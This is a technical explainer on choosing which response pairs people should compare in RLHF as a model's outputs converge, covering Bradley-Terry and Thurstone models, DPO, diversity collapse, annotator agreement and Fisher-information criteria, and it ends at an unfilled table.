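# Choosing which response pairs humans should compare as a language model's outputs converge

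## What is being chosen when people compare a model's responses?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. A developer uses many thousands of these judgements to estimate what people want, then adjusts the model to produce more of it. Developers use this method because most people can tell which of two answers they prefer, but nobody has managed to write down a formula for a good answer. The choice of which two responses to show people matters because their judgements are expensive. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert treats a contract of about half a million dollars with a data vendor as a small one.

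### One round of training

Training of this kind starts with a model that developers have trained to predict text from a large corpus and then tuned on answers that people wrote. For each prompt $x$, the model defines a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over possible responses $y$, and in this role researchers call it a *policy*. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (OpenAI, 2022) described what became the standard procedure and introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

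In each round, the developer draws a batch of prompts, and the policy generates several responses to each. A labeller sees two of the responses and picks one. The developer adds the prompt, the winner and the loser to a dataset and fits a *reward model* to it. The reward model is a second network, usually a copy of the language model changed to output a single number instead of predicting the next word. Given a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, it returns a score $r(x,y)$. The developer then updates the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable, and the new policy can supply the responses for the next round. The InstructGPT team noted that the cycle can repeat indefinitely, although most of its own comparisons came from models that had not yet been through the reinforcement learning step.

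The update needs a brake. A reward model is reliable only on responses like those in its dataset, and a policy free to chase the score would drift towards text on which the score is wrong. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood before this stage, and maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

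The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is zero when the two policies coincide and grows as the new one puts probability where the reference put little; the constant $\beta$ sets how much that costs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give another reason for the penalty, which is that it preserves variety and keeps the policy from collapsing onto single high-reward answers. How strong the pull towards sameness is can be read off the exact solution:

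$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. If one response has a unit more reward than another, optimization multiplies its odds against the other by $e^{1/\beta}$. That is about 7 when $\beta$ is 0.5 and about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1. Under a weak penalty, nearly all the probability can end up on a handful of responses. The usual result is *narrowing*: the variety of a policy's responses to the same prompt shrinks as training proceeds.

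### From choices to scores

Fitting a reward model takes some assumption about how scores turn into choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.$$

The probability that the labeller picks a given response depends only on the *reward gap*, the difference in true reward between the two responses. If the gap is 0, the labeller is equally likely to pick either one. The chance of picking the better response is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%, for a gap of 1, 88% for a gap of 2, and 95% for a gap of 3.

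The psychologist L. L. Thurstone had proposed a close relative in 1927. He supposed that each item makes a momentary impression, equal to its true value plus normally distributed noise, and that the person picks whichever impression happens to be higher. With reward measured in units of the noise in the difference, this gives

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x)=\Phi\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the distribution function of the standard normal. Here a gap of 1 gives 84%, but the contrast with 73% means little, because the two models measure reward in different units. Rescale Thurstone's so that both curves have the same slope at a tie, and a gap of 1 gives 73% under either. On close pairs the two are almost impossible to tell apart. They separate on lopsided ones: at a Bradley-Terry gap of 5, the worse response wins about once in 150 comparisons under Bradley-Terry and about once in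 1,150 under the rescaled Thurstone model.

Real labels are noisy enough for these probabilities to matter. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. On the simplifying assumption that every pair had the same gap and every labeller the same tastes, this means each labeller picked the better response about 84% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of roughly 1.6. A gap of 1 would give too little agreement, because each labeller would pick the better response 73% of the time but two labellers would agree in only about 61% of cases (0.73² + 0.27²).

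The developer chooses the reward model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. These probabilities depend only on differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves them unchanged. No number of within-prompt comparisons can therefore show whether the policy handles one prompt better than another. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) write the reward in its simplest form as $r(x,y)=\eta^\top\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is the network's internal representation of the prompt and response, and $\eta$ is a list of weights to estimate. Fitting then becomes ordinary logistic regression on the *feature difference* $\phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2)$. For a model the size of LLaMA 7B, $\phi$ has 4,096 entries, and each label provides one binary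 outcome for estimating all their weights. If the two responses have the same representation, the feature difference is zero and the label gives no information about $\eta$.

### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, removes a stage. Their starting point is the exact solution above, which they turn around so that it expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

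$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term is very hard to compute, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels from the reward gap. What remains goes straight into the Bradley-Terry formula, and the developer trains the policy itself on the comparisons by minimizing

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

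averaged over the dataset, where $y_w$ is the winner, $y_l$ the loser and $\sigma$ the logistic function. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training has doubled the winner's probability relative to the reference and halved the loser's. The implied reward gap is 0.1 × log 4, about 0.14, and the implied chance that a labeller prefers the winner is 53%. The loss therefore keeps pushing the two apart. It pushes hardest on pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly.

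DPO drops the reward network and reinforcement learning but keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption. Liu and colleagues conclude that an explicit reward model can still be better when labels are scarce or the assumed model of preferences may be wrong. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind study, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) tried several methods without a reward model and found none that could compete with their own method, which uses one.

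In its original form, DPO also has no rounds. The developer samples pairs from the reference policy, has people label them once, and trains on the result. Often the pairs come from a public dataset instead. Later online versions restore the rounds. At every step, the algorithm in *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) draws prompts, generates $M$ candidates for each from the current policy, selects $K$ pairs, obtains labels, and makes a DPO update.

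### One pair out of 120

Asghari and colleagues generate sixteen responses to each prompt, which make 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 different pairs, and collect a label for one pair. Each batch of 64 prompts therefore has 7,680 pairs and yields 64 labels. In the experiments of *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), each prompt had 100 responses, which make 4,950 pairs, again with one label per prompt.

The InstructGPT team got around the problem by having labellers rank between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine gives a result for all 36 pairs, but those results are far from independent. Nine items have 362,880 possible orders, so a full ranking carries no more information than about 19 yes-or-no answers. When the team shuffled the comparisons into one dataset as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. The team fixed this by processing all the comparisons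 from one prompt together.

When the labeling budget is spent on individual pairs, each label depends on three decisions that are easy to confuse: what to generate, which prompts to label, and which pair to show.

How responses are generated limits what people can compare. To evaluate a policy, Asghari and colleagues always take the most probable next token (a token is a word or part of one), which produces the same response every time and would leave people nothing to compare. To collect comparisons, they instead sample from the five most probable tokens, so that the responses differ enough for a choice to be informative. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) criticizes this kind of sampling as passive and argues for training that deliberately encourages novel responses. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues describe the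 drawback of seeking novelty as a new form of an old dilemma, in which a system can either try behaviour that is probably bad but would teach a lot about the reward, or stay with behaviour that already looks good. They found that most earlier work avoided this dilemma by building queries from behaviour already stored during training.

The choice of prompts tends to get less attention. Asghari and colleagues go through 200,000 prompts in random order, make one query for each, and leave the choice of prompts to future research. Other methods in the survey by Liu and colleagues choose the prompt and the pair together, and some also choose the labeller. Choosing prompts lets a developer skip those on which all the responses agree, but the dataset then no longer mirrors what users ask.

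Most of the research concerns how to choose the pair. The baseline is to draw one at random. The alternative is to score every candidate pair by how much information its label should provide, which statisticians often measure by Fisher information, and show the pair with the highest score. According to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), the original 2017 method of modern RLHF already trained several reward predictors and requested labels for the comparisons on which their predictions differed most. Asghari and colleagues do much the same with 100 small networks on top of a shared reward model, and pick the pair whose predicted preference varies most across them. One of their prompts asks whether a remark about drinking water is positive or negative. The predictions varied least for "Positive." against "Positive sentiment.", a comparison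 whose label could provide almost no information, and most for "positive" against "Neutral." A random draw could select either pair. Lambert reproduces a real example of an uninformative comparison, in which an earlier version of ChatGPT asked him to choose between two answers that were "very close in content".

### Fixed pools and fresh responses

Selection rules work in two settings, and a result from one may not carry over to the other. In *pool-based* selection, the responses already exist. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a learner that picks which of $N$ unlabelled pairs to send to the labeller, and Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* recommends this setting for production systems with fixed candidate pairs. In *fresh-response* selection, the current policy generates new candidates each round and the rule chooses among them. A pair in which the current policy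 generated both responses is an *on-policy pair*.

Both kinds of selection can be *adaptive*, which means that the labels received so far influence the next choice. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), for instance, updates an estimate of response quality as labels arrive and uses it to pick later pairs, producing a preference dataset for use with various training methods. If responses are freshly generated rather than drawn from a fixed pool, the labels also change the candidates themselves, because they alter the reward model, which in turn alters the policy that generates the next candidates. As the policy narrows, the candidates become more alike.

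The statistics also differ from those of classical ranking, which deals with a fixed set of items, such as chess players who can play each other repeatedly until their order is clear. Liu and colleagues point out that RLHF compares newly generated responses whose scores depend on the prompt. A given response may appear in only one comparison, so the label from that comparison can inform the scores of other responses only through the features they share.

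The responses being compared can come from a more or less recent version of the model. Asghari and colleagues compare an offline scheme, in which the starting policy generates every response, with a periodic one that retrains after every 400 batches (25,600 labels) and an online one that updates after every batch of 64. Commercial labelling is slower. In Lambert's account, a typical contract delivers data in weekly batches over six weeks, and practitioners call data on-policy if it comes from the current family of models. A rule that uses each label to choose the next pair would not work on that schedule.

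### Spending the budget, and what selection may cost

A developer with a fixed number of labels has to decide how to use them as the policy's responses become more similar. With 20,000 labels, the developer can compare one pair on each of 20,000 prompts or four pairs on each of 5,000. The developer can collect all the labels early, while the responses still differ, or save some for the later policy, whose mistakes users will see. According to the Stanford course, well-chosen comparisons could save 80% of annotation cost, but *Random Is Hard to Beat* finds that random selection is hard to improve on.

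Adaptive selection can make the fitted rewards less robust, because randomly drawn pairs resemble the pairs that the policy goes on to produce, while selected pairs, by design, do not. This would do little harm if people judged exactly as Bradley-Terry assumes, since any sufficiently varied set of pairs would eventually lead to the same rewards. Under *misspecification*, a mismatch between the assumed model and how people actually judge, the fitted rewards depend on which pairs the labellers saw. Much of the experimental evidence cannot reveal harm from misspecification, because Asghari and colleagues replace people with a *simulated annotator*, a large reward model trained on real human feedback, and draw each of its choices from the Bradley-Terry formula itself.

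## Do a model's responses really become alike, and what happens to the labels?

Choosing pairs carefully is worth the effort only if random pairs have become poor ones. A pair can be poor because the reward model represents its two responses almost identically, which makes it a *near-duplicate*, or because neither response is much better than the other, which makes it a *near-tie*. Two equally good stories about different people are a near-tie but not a near-duplicate. Preference training tends to produce more of both kinds of pair.

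### How a mild preference becomes a near-certain choice

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out what the standard objective does when labellers disagree. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, $y$ and $y'$, and a fraction $p$ of labellers prefers $y$. The Bradley-Terry model turns that split into a reward gap of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Putting this gap into the exact solution for the best policy under a KL penalty gives

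$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If the reference policy gives both responses equal probability and $\beta$ is 1, the trained policy reproduces the labellers' split. But Slocum and colleagues put typical values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the labellers' odds to somewhere between the tenth and the hundredth power. If 80% of labellers prefer $y$, odds of 4 to 1 become $4^{10}$ to 1, about a million to one, and the policy produces $y$ 99.9999% of the time. Milder preferences go the same way:

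| Labellers who prefer $y$ | Policy's share of $y$, $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 69% | 99.97% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Real training usually stops short of the optimum, and real prompts have more than two possible responses, so the table shows the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

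The formula does not distinguish between a population in which four out of five people firmly prefer $y$ and one in which everybody leans slightly towards $y$ but wavers. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, labellers hardly care which of two synonyms a sentence uses, yet the optimal policy nearly always uses the same one. They also grant that some sharpening is useful. In the dataset they trained on, a set of comparisons Anthropic released in 2022, labellers disagreed 37% of the time. If much of that disagreement is random error, overweighting the majority corrects for it, as a majority vote would.

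A majority vote helps only when one response is better. If twenty people judge a tied pair, they split 10–10 only 18% of the time. A reward fitted to an 11–9 split alone would lead, at $\beta=0.1$, to a policy that picks the response with 11 votes 88% of the time. A reward model reduces such errors by pooling evidence from many pairs, but any error left in the reward gap is divided by $\beta$ and then exponentiated in the policy's odds. An error of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 2.7 at $\beta=0.1$ and by 22,000 at $\beta=0.01$.

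Researchers disagree about why responses become alike. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the KL penalty, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the reward term and treats the penalty as only counteracting that effect. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) also argue that the reward term is responsible, because with no penalty, a policy that puts all its probability on one top-scoring response is optimal, even if several responses tie for the top score. Both sides accept the same solution and differ mostly in what they compare it with. The penalty adds variety compared with having no penalty, but a small $\beta$ still leaves far too little compared with a policy that mirrors the labellers' split. Developers cannot simply raise $\beta$, because that also holds the policy close to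 the reference model, whose responses people like less.

The labels may also make responses more alike. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that annotators systematically favour familiar text, which they call typicality bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarizes the finding as a tendency to prefer the response to which the base model gives higher probability, even when the two match on correctness. If labellers add a small bonus $\varepsilon\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ to the reward, the exponent on $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in the optimal policy rises from 1 to $1+\varepsilon/\beta$. With $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$ both at 0.1, a response that was four times as likely as another becomes sixteen times as likely, even if the two are equally good. Collecting more labels would give a more precise estimate of the bonus but would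 not remove it.

### How much variety models lose

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the loss of diversity stage by stage in Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters and a public checkpoint from each stage of training. They drew 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks, from summarization to story writing, and converted each response into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning. The average cosine distance between responses to the same prompt, which is 0 when they all mean the same thing, fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think, a version that reasons before it answers, and 0.11 in Instruct, which answers directly. The Vendi score, which measures the effective number of distinct responses among the 16, fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8.

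Most of the loss came before preference training began. Think lost 62% of the base model's variety in supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model imitates example answers, then lost 4% in DPO and regained 4% in reinforcement learning. Instruct lost 38%, 23% and 5% in the same stages. An analysis cited in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) instead found that supervised fine-tuning preserves variety and DPO destroys it, until the answers to any one question fall into a single cluster of meaning for 40% to 79% of the questions in the TruthfulQA benchmark. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the two findings are compatible because DPO removes whatever variety the earlier stage has left. Think had learned from the answers of only two teacher models and had little variety left for DPO to remove. Their DPO stage is also an imperfect stand-in for human feedback, since GPT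 models judged some of the pairs, and their reinforcement learning used automatically checked rewards. Still, a developer about to buy the first batch of labels may already have a narrow policy.

Absolute similarity scores are harder to interpret than comparisons with a base model. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, sampled 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. The average cosine similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, while responses to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that unrelated requests are too easy a baseline, because any two answers to one request share a topic, a vocabulary and a format. Among pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, they found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72,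 and between 20% and 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. The same-request pairs of Jiang and colleagues exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the narrowing is still present after this correction, but much smaller.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the metaphors models write about time consist of one dominant idea and many less common ones, rather than the two clusters, rivers and weavers, that Jiang and colleagues had described. They had a language model label 750 such responses from 15 models. Of these, 80.5% used a river, and the rest included pickpockets, glaciers and calligraphers. Among the 617 responses that committed to a single metaphor, 85% used a river.

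This shape helps anyone choosing pairs, because random pairs lose variety well before the batches of candidates do. Two independent draws from those 617 responses both use the river metaphor 72% of the time, yet a batch of sixteen contains at least one other metaphor 92% of the time. If a single policy wrote about rivers 95% of the time, 90% of random pairs would both be about rivers, but 56% of batches would still contain another metaphor.

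Narrowing can be much more severe when the model should answer at random. According to *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models that should choose uniformly among options give the same option in more than 94% of calls. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that responses were more varied than the target for some combinations of model and dataset.

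### Alike in meaning, and mostly on easy prompts

Karouzos and colleagues found that responses converge in meaning while their wording stays varied or becomes more varied. On story prompts, their measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A labeller comparing two such stories therefore chooses largely between phrasings of similar content.

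Responses with similar embeddings can also differ in ways that matter to people. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested topics, Think's answers moved close together in embedding space, but a classifier that tests whether one text contradicts another still found contradictions among them. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether these contradictions reflected a real range of opinion or incoherence. Schaeffer and colleagues found that cosine similarity only modestly predicts whether two responses express the same idea. A selection rule that discards pairs with similar embeddings will therefore discard some real disagreements.

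How much variety a model keeps depends a good deal on how hard the problems are. After supervised fine-tuning, Think kept 36% of the base model's variety on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which it scored 92%, and 54% on harder geometry problems on which it scored 50%. At those accuracies, a random pair would contain one right and one wrong answer at most about 15% of the time on GSM8K and 50% of the time on geometry. The rates would be that high only if every problem in a set were equally hard.

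Some of the lost variety was among wrong answers. To exclude it, Karouzos and colleagues measured distance among correct answers only. On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys formatting instructions, 83% of the loss remained. The figure was 57% to 64% for mathematics, 38% for one set of programming problems and under 10% for another. Developers have little need for human labels when a program can check the answer. They need them for tasks such as story writing, where the Vendi score fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. The less varied models also wrote better stories according to a language-model judge, winning more than 97% of comparisons with the base model.

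Models that act over many steps can become less varied in their strategies as well as their wording. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a shopping agent that always reaches a product through its brand page and has no fallback when that page is blocked.

### Why repeated rounds make it worse

Narrowing compounds when each round's responses come from the latest policy. Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for random personas, each with a first name, a city and an occupation, in a fixed data format. The reward depended only on the format, so all valid personas scored the same. They trained one copy offline with DPO, on responses collected once from the starting model, and another online, on responses from its own current version. They then drew 10,000 outputs from each and counted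 distinct names, cities and occupations as a share of valid personas. These shares averaged 20.4% after offline training and 8.5% after online training.

The starting model's score of 24.1% is not reliable evidence that offline training was harmful too, because fewer than half of that model's outputs were valid and the share of distinct values falls as a sample grows. The offline model produced more distinct first names than the starting model, roughly 2,280 against 1,390, while the online model produced about 1,160. Both trained models gave valid output more than 99% of the time, so the gap between them is reliable, although training on a single prompt is an extreme case.

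The loop works through sampling. A response with a probability of 1% appears in about 15% of batches of sixteen. If its probability falls to 0.1%, it appears in fewer than 2%, so labellers get almost no chance to show that it was good. Some developers also reset the reference policy to the latest model after each round, which makes the exponents add up. With $\beta=0.5$ and a reward gap of 1, three fully optimized rounds multiply the better response's odds by about 400, compared with about 7 for one round.

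### How reliable are labels on close pairs?

The 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's labellers is an average over easy and hard pairs, and published datasets often don't show how much labellers disagree on the hard ones. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five people judge which response in each pair was better, on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better", with no option to call a tie. They measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The raw labels scored 0.489. Keeping the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropping the 10% of pairs on which even those were far apart raised the score to 0.843. Dropping another 22%, on which the judgements averaged out to no preference, raised it to 0.878.

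That last figure comes from a dataset with most near-ties removed. The larger *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports 0.890, but *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found a kappa of 0.268 in MultiPref, which has four judgements per pair. Preferences diverged on about 39% of those pairs.

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, tested whether the stated strength of a preference predicts agreement among annotators. They checked whether one annotator chose the same response as the others on HelpSteer3 pairs where the others were unanimous. When the others had expressed a weak preference, that annotator agreed 96.35% of the time. When the preference was moderate or strong, the agreement rate was 100% across 3,929 votes.

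Human judgements are rarely that consistent. A filter like the one in HelpSteer2-Preference would produce this result by itself. If it removes every pair whose judgements span more than two points, no remaining pair can have one annotator calling $y$ "better" and another calling $y'$ even slightly better. The direction of the result is believable, but the 96% figure does not estimate how often people agree on a newly sampled near-tie.

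People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their judgements after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. With so few comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%. If every pair had the same gap, 68% would mean each judgement matches the person's settled preference 80% of the time, the same split that becomes 99.9999% in Slocum and colleagues' calculation. The "slightly better" judgements were so inconsistent that the team tested its models only on the "much better" ones.

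Reward models also have trouble with close pairs. RewardBench, a standard test, pairs a good response with a bad one in its Chat category and a great response with a good one in Chat-Hard. The plain Bradley-Terry reward model that Wang and colleagues trained chose correctly 97.5% of the time on Chat and 80.3% on Chat-Hard, so its error rate rose nearly eightfold. Their best model scored 97.5% and 85.7%. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, used as a judge without special training, fell from 97.2% to 70.2%. These models all date from 2024. The two categories also differ in their prompts, so the smaller gap in quality explains only part of the drop.

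Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each of 500 pairs of responses to open-ended requests. The average human preference correlated less with the scores of leading reward models and language-model judges on pairs that most people considered similar in quality. Part of this drop occurs because any correlation shrinks when the human scores hardly vary. But reward models also gave clearly different scores to responses that people liked equally, and training with a weak KL penalty will push the policy toward the higher-scoring ones.

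Labels on near-ties can still be informative. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the cases where they had given both the same helpfulness rating.

### What decides the label when quality does not

Wang and colleagues left out the tie option to make annotators look harder at small differences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) instead recommends an "unsure" button, on the grounds that a forced choice can hide real uncertainty and that annotators in a hurry may go by superficial features. The HelpSteer2-Preference data partly support both approaches. Forced choices revealed consistent preferences between equally rated responses, but they also produced the 22% of pairs whose labels cancelled out.

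Presentation order seems to matter more on close pairs. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators favored the second response in 56% of "slightly better" verdicts and 52% of stronger ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the response people read last makes a stronger impression, but also say that stronger models may have written more of the second responses.

The typicality bias that Zhang and colleagues describe is direct evidence that human annotators favour familiar text. The evidence that they favour longer answers is weaker, because the clearest demonstrations involve model judges. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reviews findings that such judges prefer longer answers, answers in a particular position regardless of content, and text that is easy for them to predict. In the paper's own experiments, post-training made a model's writing more predictable but barely changed its preferences as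 a judge. Labels from simulated annotators carry these biases, and experiments that rely on those labels cannot count the biases as errors.

A small labelling bias does the most harm when two responses are nearly tied. Suppose labellers unconsciously add 0.3 to the reward of the longer response. If the shorter one is better by 2, they pick it 85% of the time instead of 88%. If it is better by only 0.1, they pick it 45% of the time, and collecting more labels makes the wrong answer look more certain. At $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy would then give the longer, slightly worse response 88% of the time. As a policy's responses converge in content, more of the remaining differences are in length and phrasing, so a growing share of the labels falls on pairs where such biases can decide the outcome.

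## How much does one comparison teach?

Near-ties and near-duplicates both produce nearly random labels, but a developer can learn far more from a tie between two very different responses than from a tie between two paraphrases. Fisher information quantifies this difference by measuring how much more precise a label is expected to make the estimate of the reward parameters.

### The information in one label

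Take the linear reward $r(x,y)=\eta^\top\phi(x,y)$ and write $\Delta=\phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2)$ for the feature difference. The reward gap is then $\eta^\top\Delta$, and under the Bradley-Terry model the labeller picks $y_1$ with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\eta^\top\Delta})$. Let $z$ be 1 if the labeller picks $y_1$ and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of the label is $z\log p+(1-z)\log(1-p)$, and its derivative with respect to the weights $\eta$ is

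$$(z-p)\,\Delta.$$

This derivative is the pull of the label on the estimate. The pull is weak if the choice was predictable, because $z-p$ is then small, and it always points along the feature difference. At the true weights the pull averages to zero, and its covariance is the Fisher information. Since $z$ has variance $p(1-p)$,

$$\mathcal{I}=p(1-p)\,\Delta\Delta^\top.$$

*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) bases its rules for choosing pairs on this expression. The outer product $\Delta\Delta^\top$ is a matrix with $\Delta_j\Delta_k$ in row $j$ and column $k$. Along any direction $u$ in the space of weights, the information is $p(1-p)(u^\top\Delta)^2$, so it grows with the square of the distance between the responses in that direction. If the responses differ only in politeness, the label gives information only about the weight on politeness.

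The information from independent labels adds up. With enough labels, the inverse of the total information approximates the covariance of the estimated weights, so four times the information halves the standard errors. Each label gives information about only one direction in the space of weights. To estimate 4,096 weights, as for LLaMA 7B, a developer therefore needs at least 4,096 labels, on pairs whose differences are linearly independent, before the labels alone can determine every weight.

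The same argument works for any curve $F$ that turns reward gaps into probabilities. A small change in the weights moves the probability by an amount proportional to $F'$, the slope of the curve at that gap, and the information depends on the square of this movement divided by the variance of the label. For the logistic curve, $F'$ equals $p(1-p)$, which gives the formula above. For the Thurstone model, Graßhoff, Großmann and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Design for Probit Choice Models with Dependent Utilities*, derive the counterpart. If the noise in the difference has standard deviation 1 and the reward gap is $g$, it is

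$$\mathcal{I}=\frac{n(g)^2}{\Phi(g)\,\big(1-\Phi(g)\big)}\,\Delta\Delta^\top,$$

where $n$ is the standard normal density.

At an exact tie, the factor in front of $\Delta\Delta^\top$ is 1/4 for Bradley-Terry and $2/\pi$, about 0.64, for Thurstone. These values differ only because the two models use different units. If Thurstone's curve is rescaled to have the same slope as Bradley-Terry's at a tie, its factor is also 1/4. At a Bradley-Terry gap of 5, the factor is 0.0066 under Bradley-Terry and 0.0039 under the rescaled Thurstone model.

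### Close in quality, far apart in content

In classical ranking, how much a comparison of two different items teaches depends only on how close their scores are. *The Semi-Algebraic Geometry of Optimal Designs for the Bradley-Terry Model* (Kahle, Röttger and Schwabe, 2019) studies a fixed set of items, each with its own score and no other features. The feature difference between two items is then 1 for one item, −1 for the other and 0 for the rest, so any two distinct items are equally different. Comparing an item with itself gives no information. For distinct items, only $p(1-p)$ varies, and it is largest when their scores are equal. Similarly, Shen and colleagues point out that a chess game between a world champion and a beginner reveals little about either player.

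Language model responses can be anywhere between identical and completely different, so the feature difference matters too. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, state both conditions in their Lemma 4.4. It covers nonlinear reward models, provided that the reward changes smoothly with the parameters $\theta$ and that some setting of $\theta$ reproduces the true reward exactly. With many labels, the covariance of the estimate is at most proportional to the inverse of

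$$\Sigma_\star=\mathbb{E}\big[w(x)\,p(1-p)\,gg^\top\big],\qquad g=\nabla_\theta r(x,y_1)-\nabla_\theta r(x,y_2),$$

where $w(x)$ is a weight on the prompt and the average runs over prompts and pairs. In the linear case the gradient of the reward is just $\phi$, so $g$ is the feature difference. The best pairs are close in reward, which makes $p(1-p)$ large, and far apart in gradient.

The lemma also applies to DPO, where the reward is implicit in the policy. The reward's gradient is $\beta$ times the gradient of the response's log-probability, so a label's information about the policy's parameters is proportional to $\beta^2$. For the same two responses and the same $p$, a label gives a hundredth as much information at $\beta=0.1$ as at $\beta=1$. When $\beta$ is small, even a large change in the policy has little effect on the implied reward gap, so the labels constrain the policy only loosely.

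A comparison provides more information when the two responses have closer rewards or more different features, and the feature difference usually offers more room for improvement. The agreement rate among InstructGPT's labellers corresponded to a typical reward gap of about 1.6, at which $p(1-p)$ is 0.14. Replacing such a pair with an exact tie would raise the information by a factor of 1.8, the largest gain possible from narrowing the gap, because $p(1-p)$ cannot exceed 1/4. Doubling the feature difference while keeping the gap the same would raise the information by a factor of 4, and two unrelated stories can be far more than twice as far apart as two paraphrases.

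The feature difference is also easier to find, because a developer can compute it before collecting any labels. $p$ depends on the unknown weights, so the developer has to estimate it from the current reward model. But the feature difference is only useful if the model represents the responses well. If a reward model represents a correct proof and a subtly broken one almost identically, the formula assigns the pair almost no information, even though a mathematician would find the choice easy and important. The linear formula also doesn't account for changes in the representation when the whole network is retrained.

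### A worked example

Suppose first that responses differ only in accuracy, and that its true weight is 1. Two responses whose accuracy differs by $d$ then have a reward gap of $d$, and comparing them gives $d^2p(1-p)$ of information about the weight. A near-tie is always a near-duplicate here, because the responses can't differ in any other feature.

Now add a second feature, warmth, whose true weight is 0 because people are indifferent to it. Two responses that are equally accurate but differ in warmth by $d$ are tied however large $d$ is, and the information about the weight on warmth is $d^2/4$. The table compares the two cases and gives the approximate number of labels needed to estimate the weight with a standard error of 0.1.

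| Distance $d$ | How often the more accurate response wins | Information about accuracy | Labels needed | Information about warmth, from a tie | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
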